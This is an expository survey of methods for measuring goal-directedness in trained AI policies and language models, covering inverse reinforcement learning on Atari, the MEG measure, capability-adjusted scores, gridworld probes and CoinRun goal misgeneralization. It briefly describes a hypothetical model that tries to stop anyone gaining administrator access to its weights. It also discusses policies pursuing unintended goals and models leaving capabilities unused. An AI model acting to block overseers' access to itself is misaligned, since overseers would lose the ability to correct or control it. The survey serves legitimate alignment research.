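Researchers have attempted one part of these computations, finding a reward function that explains how an Atari policy plays, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). When Tucker and colleagues tried it in 2018, reinforcement learning already beat humans on 70% of Atari games, but no IRL algorithm had reached human level on them. They knew of only one earlier attempt to apply IRL to video games. It trained a classifier to tell an expert's play from other play and used the classifier's output as a reward, but it rarely did better than copying the expert's moves.

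They adapted a method called adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network f and a policy π together. The policy learns to earn the reward that f assigns. The reward network learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the policy's, using

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [ exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) ]

as the probability that move a in state s came from the expert. Because the two networks improve in alternation, nobody has to solve the game from scratch for each new reward function. The search for unknown-utility MEG would need some shortcut of this kind on Atari, so the results are relevant to it.

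The expert was a trained policy. Tucker and colleagues trained it on the game's own points, recorded eight trajectories, and then tested whether adversarial IRL could recover a reward function from these recordings. A minimal adaptation of the method never did better than random play on Atari, so they made three changes:

- They trained the reward network on several rounds of the policy's play at a time, because a single round of 1,024 steps was too little data and the network overfitted.
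- They kept the mean and spread of the rewards constant, so that the policy wasn't learning from a scale that kept shifting.
- They compressed the screen before giving it to the reward network. Standard compression networks tended to lose small objects such as the ball, so they built one that sorts pixels into a few classes of object, which works because simple video games use few colours.

They first tried Catcher, a simple non-Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. The best versions played about as well as the expert, though results varied a lot between runs. The larger training set accounted for most of the improvement, and compressing the screen didn't help.

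On Enduro, the minimal adaptation scored 0. The improved versions scored some points, but far fewer than the expert's 400. Their policies had apparently learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

Tucker and colleagues give two reasons, besides the size of the input, why video games are hard for IRL. First, points often depend on tiny differences, such as whether a shot hits its target or misses by one pixel. Second, experts do different things in similar situations. If an expert dodges an obstacle sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, a reward network may learn to reward both moves about equally, and a policy trained on that reward may switch back and forth between them and crash.

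In the Enduro experiment, the researchers knew what the expert had been trained to do, and the game's points would presumably have explained its play fairly well, but the search still didn't find a reward function that led to good play. A low score from a similar search on an Atari policy with an unknown goal would therefore be little evidence that the policy isn't goal-directed.

However, Tucker and colleagues judged a reward function by how many points a policy trained on it earned, while MEG depends on how well a utility function predicts the original policy's moves. A reward function can predict those moves well and still produce a policy that scores badly. For example, if the expert holds down the accelerator most of the time, a reward for accelerating would predict most of the expert's moves, but a policy trained on it would collide constantly. The Enduro reward function might therefore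 have given a fairly high MEG, but Tucker and colleagues didn't measure it.

In theory, when adversarial IRL works perfectly, f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert makes move a in state s. In the Enduro experiments, the reward network received the moves as well as the screens, so even full success would only have copied the expert's policy into a reward function, which is the trivial fit that MEG was designed to exclude. In Catcher, reward networks that received only the state did about as well as those that also received the moves.

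The following year, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cited these experiments as showing that IRL was unsuccessful on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. That is a little harsher than Tucker and colleagues' own account. The 2019 paper proposes learning from demonstrations that someone has ranked, at least approximately, from worse to better. It presents this as less work than an earlier method by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which required people to make thousands of comparisons between pairs of clips during training.

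A ranking of games makes the goal easier to infer because it contains information that the moves alone don't. With it, a policy can even learn to play better than the demonstrator. But a frozen policy doesn't come with a ranking of its games, and a researcher who ranks them by points has already supplied the goal they were trying to find. Researchers could instead rank recordings from different stages of training, assuming that later ones are better, but this would tend to recover the goal that was rewarded in training, which may differ from the goal the policy learned.

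### Changing the game after training

It takes much less computation to change a game after training and watch what a frozen policy does. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the ball's height. A policy could therefore play well by following the opponent's paddle and ignoring the ball. Its score in the ordinary game wouldn't reveal this, but its behavior in a changed game could.

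Suppose a researcher changes Pong so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the policy's side. This shouldn't make the game harder for a player who watches the ball. If the policy's score falls from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, it must have been relying on the opponent's movements.

The drop by itself isn't a goal-directedness score. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Ordinary game | Changed game | Behaviour in the changed game |
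|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the opponent's paddle | 21 | −21 | Keeps level with the opponent |
| Breaks down on unfamiliar screens | 21 | −21 | Moves at random |
| Untrained | −21 | −21 | Moves at random |

The first two policies have the same drop, but only the first still behaves as if it were pursuing something. The untrained policy has no drop because it had no performance to lose. If a small drop were taken as a sign of goal-directedness, the untrained policy would rank highest.

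To turn the test into a score, the researcher has to state candidate goals and check how well each predicts the policy's moves in the changed game. Working out the predictions for "stay level with the opponent's paddle" requires no planning, because the best move at each step is to go towards the opponent's height. Suppose the policy can move up, move down or stay, and makes the best move 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. This goal then predicts its moves better than chance by 0.70 nats per step, out of a maximum of 1.10. The policy that breaks down would score about 0 for the same goal. The researcher needs the changed game to tell "stay level with the ball" from "stay level with the opponent", because the two goals predict nearly the same moves in the ordinary game.

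The first policy may be trying to return the ball and using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is, or its goal may have nothing to do with the ball. One description attributes the failure to a false belief and the other to an unintended goal. Both fit the policy's moves in both versions of the game, so comparing the versions doesn't show which is right. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* calls the lack of knowledge about an agent's beliefs an intrinsic limitation of studying policies in MDPs.

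Many other changes would also make the game harder. A faster ball lowers a policy's score whether or not the policy is directed at winning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found a similar effect in small grids, where the share of optimal moves fell as the grids became larger and had more obstacles.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* accounts for task difficulty by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. An agent that does its best with limited ability is therefore fully goal-directed, even if it performs badly. A Pong policy that misses a faster ball may be doing its best, but if it could follow the ball and doesn't, it would get a lower score. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to test the ability separately, for example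 by checking whether a second network can work out the ball's position from the policy network's activations.

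## Language models as the policy being scored

A language model fits the definition of a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. The state is the text so far, and the actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) in the model's vocabulary. Adding the chosen token to the text gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic. Meta's Llama-2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so their maximum MEG is ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, per token.

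### Why a model's own text is a poor target

Suppose a model always picks its most probable token, so it answers a certain question with the same 100 tokens every time. A utility function that assigns 1 to this exact answer and 0 to all others makes each of the model's choices the only optimal one. The model's MEG for that utility function is the maximum, about 1,037 nats. A model with random weights would score the same on a utility function built this way from its own answer, because it also repeats that answer. Any deterministic policy can be fit trivially like this, so MacDermott and colleagues expect little insight from scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

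The problem remains when chatbots sample their tokens at random, as they usually do. If the utility of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces it, a soft-optimal policy with β = 1 produces each text with the model's own probability. MEG then equals its maximum possible value minus the entropy of the model's output, so it measures only how predictable the text is, and a model that repeated one word forever would get the top score.

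A target outside the text is more informative. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a model on a server that tries to stop anyone from getting administrator access to its weights. Whether someone has access is a fact about the server, and many different texts could affect it. MacDermott and colleagues hope to use a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers, as the input to the utility function. They would have to choose the layer carefully, because the last hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. A utility function that takes that state as input could again reward the model's own choices.

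### Llama-2 with sparse and dense losses

Xu and Rivera applied their classifier method to Llama-2-7B. They couldn't draw random rewards and train a policy for each, so they used ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing texts. They defined two versions of the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are, to stand in for dense and sparse rewards. The dense loss covered every token in a text, and the sparse loss covered only one or ten tokens chosen at random.

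Xu and Rivera fine-tuned one copy of the model with the one-token loss and another with the dense loss, both on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For the test, they fine-tuned further copies on Orca-Math, another set of word problems, with the one-token, ten-token and dense losses.

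The classifier rated the one-token model as most likely to be sparse, the ten-token model next and the dense model last, although it had not been trained on ten-token models. A second classifier, trained on ten-token and dense models but not one-token models, gave the same order. The results changed little with another random seed.

Xu and Rivera also report an accuracy of over 70% "for the dense loss function". If this is the share of dense examples that the classifier labelled correctly, it means little without the share for sparse examples, because a classifier that labelled everything dense would score 100%. The same problem applies to their tentative result of about 66% on a model trained with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers and that they count as sparse. The order of the three models is better evidence because it doesn't depend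 on the classifier's cutoff between dense and sparse.

This is evidence that the training loss has a detectable effect on the activations, and that this effect carries over from one set of word problems to another. Inferring goal-directedness from it relies on a weak analogy between loss and reward. A policy trained on a sparse reward has to discover how to obtain that reward. The training here involved no reinforcement learning. The dataset supplied the text, so the model's predictions did not affect what it saw next, and even the one-token loss specified the correct token.

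If the single token is equally likely to come from anywhere in the text, the one-token loss is on average equal to the dense loss. Both kinds of training therefore push the model towards the same predictions, whereas in Taxi, sparse and dense rewards generally make different policies optimal. One-token training is noisier, however, and the Llama-2 classifiers may have learned to detect how noisy the training was. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifiers may be picking up on peculiarities of their fine-tuning process, and they didn't test other kinds of model.

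(The printed code raises a further doubt. It selects the random tokens for the predictions and for the correct answers in two separate calls. Unless both calls return the same positions, the sparse loss compared the prediction at one position with the correct token from another, and a classifier could easily detect the damage.)

Xu and Rivera kept the idea of distinguishing between two ways of producing a policy, but dropped the random goals, the environment and the actions. Their classifier took the model's internals as input instead of its behaviour.

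### Capabilities a model has but doesn't use

For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

where R_actual is the model's average return, R_random is the average return of random choices, and R_capable is the best average return that a policy with the model's capabilities could achieve.

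Suppose a model has three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Random pairs average 16 cm, and the best pair gives 18 cm. If the model can measure well enough to average 17.7 cm but its towers average 17.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random out of the 1.7 cm it could have gained, for a score of about 0.71.

The researchers estimated R_capable by testing each skill separately. In the tower task, a model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of 25 readings by about 0.2 cm. The researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation added a recorded error to the true height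 of every block, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded their true heights. The average is the return expected from a model that measures as carefully in the full task as it does when measuring is its only task.

The four main tasks used three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
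| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Find such a division and build it | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment had a 20% chance of replacing each of the model's actions with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.

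The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now well behind the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the first two seemed to fall a little short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though a score of 1 was within the margin of error. Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

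Much of the shortfall came from careless measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor tower. The length of the conversation didn't explain the decline.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost flawless at building a given arrangement but no better than the others at the whole task, so their scores were lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in Information Gathering, but they remained well below what its measuring skill allowed.

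The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the separate tests. A model that took a single reading per block everywhere would score about 1, because the method would count its carelessness as a lack of skill. The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on small tasks requiring less goal-directedness than large ones. They also measure only the goal in the prompt. A model may stop measuring because its developers fine-tuned it to finish quickly or keep its output short, in which case it is pursuing another goal rather than none.

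Like known-utility MEG, this score uses a stated goal, an average return and a comparison with random choice. It leaves out MEG's prediction of individual actions, and therefore Dennett's criterion, and it does not search for unknown goals. Researchers therefore need only the results of a model's runs, not its weights or token probabilities. However, the task must divide into skills that they can test separately.

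### Comparing agents with an optimal policy

Gridworlds allow a closer comparison with the earlier measures because the optimal policy is easy to compute. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The model sees the whole grid as text, reasons, and then moves one cell up, down, left or right.

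The policy being scored is the model's distribution over moves, which the token probabilities don't provide. Once the model has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, even though it might choose a different move on the next run. The researchers therefore ran the model ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each move.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the moves were optimal, and on the largest, 78.7% were. Walls made a bigger difference, since all moves were optimal on open grids but only 66.6% were in mazes without circular paths. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how particular grids looked.

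The researchers didn't compute MEG, but the figures allow a rough comparison. In a maze without circular paths, only one move is optimal in each square. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the other three moves, an observer who knew the goal and the error rate would predict its moves 0.38 nats per step better than chance, out of a possible 1.39. On an open grid, two moves are usually equally good, so the observer's advantage is typically only 0.69 nats per step, even for a flawless agent.

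A second set of grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The researchers suspect the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually mean progress in games. A score for the stated goal would count these moves as errors. Testing whether "collect the key" predicts them requires scoring it as a second candidate goal.

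### Reading beliefs and values from activations

An agent that is wrong about where the walls are may make bad moves while sensibly pursuing its goal. The same researchers tried to detect such cases by training a probe, a small network, to read the contents of each square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. The researchers then computed the optimal policy for the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, and they attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to faulty beliefs.

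This seems too generous without a baseline. With only four possible moves, often two of them optimal, a move that is suboptimal on the real grid will often be optimal on some other map by chance. The decoded maps also explained the model's behaviour less well overall, with 82.5% of moves optimal on them and about 87% on the real grids. The researchers attribute this to the probe, which had to choose one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidates for each, the decoded maps did better than the real grids, but every extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

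In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked in the models' activations for the value of each move instead of a map. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 5 × 5 grids where the agent sees only the four neighbouring squares but keeps a record of what it has seen. They used a linear probe on the activations to estimate how far from the goal each move would leave the agent, given the squares revealed so far. The last column of the table gives the share of situations in which the probe identified the best move but the model preferred a worse one.

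| Model | Reached the goal | Went back and forth | Best move readable, worse move preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% | 34.2% |

Conversely, the model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8% of situations. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their options but don't reliably use it.

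The loops would make a search for unknown goals misleading, because a looping agent could get a high unknown-utility MEG without making progress, like the mouse that moves back and forth in the corridor. Both gridworld studies avoid this by fixing the goal. They keep two parts of the earlier measures, the MDP (or a partially observed version of it) and the comparison with the best available move. They drop the search over goals and the single score, and add an account of what the agent may believe.

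The two studies interpret the errors of GPT-OSS-20B in nearly opposite ways. The first finds that the model often acts well given its inaccurate map of the grid, which would attribute many of its errors to limited capability. The second finds that the network almost always contained the information needed for the better move, which suggests unused capability. Both could be right, since the studies used different grids and probes. But a probe shows only that someone can extract information from a network, and the researchers had trained these probes on the correct answers.

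Changing the activations tests more directly whether the model uses the information. In the first study, altering a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves. Luo and colleagues pushed activations in the direction their probe had identified, with weak and inconsistent effects. They also learned a different direction from how activations change when a square switches between free and blocked. Steering the model along this direction shifted its preferences between moves more consistently, mainly in the later layers.

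## Why many reward functions fit the same policy

Scoring a policy for one goal measures how well that goal predicts the policy's actions, but another goal may predict them just as well. The best-known example among trained policies comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character moves through a level to reach a coin.

### The policy that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well trained agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles. It earns a reward only by collecting the coin, which is always at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills it, and each level lasts at most 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need.

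Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. The trained policy reached the coin competently. When they moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level, the policy generally ignored it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The training levels had differed in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so training never separated "get the coin" from "get to the right-hand end". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result with the coin in the middle of the level.

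Counting coins gives a misleading picture of this policy, because a character that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that a policy trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the trained policy may have got the coin in 3.63 percentage points more levels entirely because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. The policy did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

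Known-utility MEG would have trouble here too. It could give this policy a fairly high score for "get the coin" even on the randomised levels, because it compares the policy with random play, which presumably seldom gets far into a level. A researcher would notice the problem only by also scoring "get to the right-hand end" and finding that this goal predicts the moves better.

Another possibility is that the policy learned to go to the wall, since the coin was next to a wall in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The policy reached it 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time. But on 950 images, the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, its estimate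 was highest just before the character went through. "Move right" therefore fits the policy and "reach the wall" fits the critic, although both were trained together on a reward for coins.

Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in the changed environment and the agent mixture gives its trajectories there a higher average probability than the device mixture does. They computed the mixtures only for the scripted gridworld paths. They judged the CoinRun policies directly by their behaviour, counting how often the character reached the end without the coin and how often it died or got stuck. These counts are good evidence that the policies were competent and weren't looking for the coin, but they aren't a goal-directedness score.

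### The same ambiguity in five squares

The five-square corridor is small enough that we can compute the scores. A mouse starts in square 3 and moves right twice. For the goal "coin", its utility is minus its distance to the coin, summed over both steps. For the goal "right end", the utility uses the distance to square 5 instead.

If the coin is always in square 5, the two utility functions are identical. Moving right twice gives a utility of −1 − 0 = −1, and the other three sequences of moves give −3, −5 and −7. The mouse follows the only optimal sequence, so its MEG for both goals is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), the maximum for two choices between two moves.

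If the coin is always in square 1, moving right twice gives −3 − 4 = −7, the worst possible result. MEG for "coin" is still 1.39, because MacDermott and colleagues score a uniquely worst policy the same as a uniquely best one. Their signed variant would give −1.39.

Now suppose the coin is in square 1 or square 5 with equal probability and the mouse can see where it is. The mouse that always moves right has an average utility of −4 for "coin". Random moves also average −4, so this mouse's MEG for "coin" is 0.

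| Where the coin is | MEG for "coin" | MEG for "right end" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Always on the left | 1.39 (signed: −1.39) | 1.39 |
| Left or right at random | 0 | 1.39 |

Comparing agents with devices can't separate the two goals either while the coin stays on the right. In this corridor, it can't even separate an agent from a device. Suppose that devices receive no observations, so they have only one context. With two possible moves, the device formula of Orseau and colleagues gives two moves to the right a probability of 1! × 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3. Moving right is the only best move at both steps under either goal, so the agent formula also gives 1/(2 + 1) × 1/C(2, 2) = 1/3. The posterior probability of an agent is one half.

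A longer recording wouldn't distinguish an agent that errs on an unknown fraction of its steps from a device that goes right with an unknown probability. The two are the same model, and after n moves to the right and m to the left, both formulas give n! × m! / (n + m + 1)!.

Moving the coin at random makes a large difference for a mouse that follows it. Suppose the mouse makes ten runs, five with the coin on each side, and takes two steps towards the coin each time. The blind device gives the resulting ten moves right and ten moves left a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. An agent mixture with the goals "coin" and "right end" gives them at least 1 in 42, so the odds are about 92,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. If a device's moves could depend on the coin's side, the odds would fall to about 3 to 1.

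For the mouse that always moves right, the device mixture assigns the twenty moves a probability of 1/21, and the agent mixture assigns them about 1/42 because half of its weight is on the wrong goal. The odds are 2 to 1 for a device, however many runs the observer records. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this mouse would therefore not be a case of goal misgeneralization, although it goes straight to the wrong end whenever the coin is on the left. The CoinRun policy would probably qualify, because getting past moving obstacles takes more than one fixed rule, but this again depends on which devices are on the list.

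### All the rewards that fit

"Coin" and "right end" are two candidates that a person would think of, but many others also fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. A policy belongs to a reward function in this sense if no other move, in any state, leads to a state worth more, where the worth of a state is what the same policy would earn from there on. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives this condition from the Bellman equation. For rewards that depend only on the state, it reads

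(P_π − P_a) × (I − γP_π)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0, for every action a

where R is the list of rewards, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, P_a holds those for taking action a everywhere, and I is the identity matrix.

For the mouse that always moves right, this gives five inequalities, one for each square. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for square 5 and 0 elsewhere satisfies them, and so does a reward of 0 everywhere. A less obvious solution is a reward of 1 for square 5, 1.5 for square 2, and 0 elsewhere. The mouse can't stay in square 2 because it has to move left or right at every step. Going back and forth between squares 1 and 2 gives it an average reward of 0.75 per step, while it can stay in square 5 by pushing against the wall and get 1 per step. Moving right remains optimal from every square as long as the reward for square 2 is at most 1.71.

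Because the conditions are linear, the sum of two reward functions that fit also fits, as does any positive multiple of one. Researchers therefore need another rule to choose one from the large set that results. The first algorithms selected the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is a convention, since the other functions in the set fit the policy's behaviour equally well. Xu and Rivera's measure uses the size of the set instead.

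Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of policy unchanged. One such change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. Suppose the original reward is 1 for each step that ends in square 5, and Φ is minus the number of the square. Moving from square 3 to square 4 now costs 0.6, and moving from 3 to 2 earns 1.2. The new reward function appears to favour going left, but the added terms cancel along any path except for −Φ of the starting square. Every policy that starts in square 3 therefore earns exactly 3 more than before, and always moving right is still optimal.

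Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the reward function, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, leave a soft-optimal policy with a known β the same. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. An optimal policy leaves much more about the reward function undetermined, including the bonus for square 2. A mouse that sometimes errs provides more information than a flawless one, which shows only which moves are best. The more reward a mistake loses, the less often the mouse makes it, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. If only recordings of behavior are available, not the policy itself, the rewards for situations that never occur are also unknown, and for an optimal policy the rewards in states it never visits are almost unconstrained.

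These results assume unlimited data and an optimal or soft-optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly in practice.

Restricting what the utility function may depend on removes some of this freedom. If the utility in the corridor depends only on the square the mouse enters, the only possible shaping adds the same constant to every square. The bonus for square 2 is still possible because it comes from observing only optimal moves. Potential shaping does not change the MEG score, since utility functions with the same soft-optimal policies make the same predictions, but the ambiguity does affect which utility function is named as the goal.

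### What varied environments remove

Engineers can vary the training environment, which may change what the policy learns. Researchers can also vary the environment in which they score a finished policy, which may change what they can infer about it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the policies became much better at going for it, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that policies trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere. In their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region in the upper right corner, but the networks kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. There seems to be no general answer to how much variation is enough.

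A little variation is also enough for scoring to separate two known goals. If the coin is on the left in 2% of the runs, the mouse that always moves right has a MEG of 1.16 for "coin" and 1.39 for "right end". The difference is only 0.23 per run, but over 50 runs, one of them with the coin on the left, it adds up to odds of about 100,000 to 1 for "right end".

The variation has to separate the candidate goals. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding runs in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem, the policy went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Moving the yellow line around further would never have shown whether the policy responded to colour or shape. To test that, someone had to think of both possibilities and build a maze in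 which they led to different places.

The same applies to the dynamics of an environment. Take the mouse on the icy floor again, which lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75. Here are two reward functions that give each choice the same average:

| Choice and outcome | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses right, lands right | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses right, lands left | 0 | 3 |
| Chooses left, lands right | 1 | 0 |
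| Chooses left, lands left | 0 | 1/3 |

Choosing right is worth 0.75 on average and choosing left is worth 0.25 under both reward A and reward B, so no amount of behaviour on the ice can show which one the mouse has. If someone clears the ice, a mouse with reward A still goes right, but a mouse with reward B goes left. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward function can fit the behaviour perfectly in one environment and, in another, give any average value to each action whose outcome probabilities have changed. They note that the result relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If the reward here depended only on the landing square, reward B would be impossible.

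Watching the mouse on both floors rules out one of the two functions, and Skalse and colleagues suggest more generally that data from several MDPs could reduce ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the ideal case, in which observing optimal policies in a class of environments with all possible dynamics would leave only differences of scale and an added constant, which don't affect preferences. Varied environments can therefore separate any two goals that call for different moves somewhere, provided the system acts optimally and the observer sees it where those moves differ.

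### Goals and irrationality

When a trained policy doesn't act optimally, as is often the case, there is a different ambiguity that more environments can't remove. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and wants to recover both R and p.

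Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Suppose a mouse runs away from a coin wherever the coin is. The mouse may dislike coins and plan well, or it may like coins and plan as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same moves in every environment.

The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help. They consider three degenerate explanations of a policy:

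- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whatever pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes;
- a planner that takes whatever pays least immediately, with a reward of −1 for each action the policy takes.

Adding the short instruction "run the planner on the reward function" to the simplest explanation that fits produces the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three degenerate explanations, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

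This shows that the degenerate explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be, but not that they are simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann give a less formal argument that they are simpler. A sensible account of a person has to say how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, and that the same person may change their mind about it. A sensible account therefore needs information that the policy doesn't contain. The claim seems plausible for people, but they state it as a conjecture, and how short an explanation is depends on the programming language used to write it.

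Acting on an inferred goal could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that if an observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy the observer follows, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible.

Goal-directedness measures avoid this by fixing the planner in advance. MEG, for example, assumes soft-optimal choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and can't be derived from observation. MEG still leaves some of the ambiguity because it allows β to be negative. The score of 1.39 for "coin" with the coin always on the left comes from a planner with negative β, which favors actions with lower utility.

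If someone has computed a policy by dynamic programming, the planner is known and doesn't need to be separated from the reward function. For a trained network, the engineers know the learning algorithm, but not how the network turns whatever goal it may have into actions. A policy that gets stuck in a corner may plan badly there, or it may have learned a goal that includes the corner. Which explanation fits better under a soft-optimal model depends partly on the model's built-in assumptions about mistakes.

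### Whether behaviour can separate agents from devices

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system has a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its mathematical companion question whether behaviour could show this. They describe a system only by the probabilities of its outputs given its inputs. To interpret the system as an agent, an observer imagines an environment that responds to its actions and marks each step as a success or not. The system does not see these marks. Its policy is optimal if no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs as well as its goal, so it need not resemble the real one.

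Every policy is optimal for some environment of this kind, such as one where success doesn't depend on the actions. A stricter test is whether a policy is the only optimal one for some environment. Every deterministic policy passes, because the observer can imagine an environment in which the first departure from the policy's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A policy that chooses at random always fails, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well. A rock and a chess program both pass, so the test only separates deterministic systems from random ones.

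*Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and presents it as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further, saying their work calls into question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be distinguished this way. They note that Orseau and colleagues begin with well-defined classes of each.

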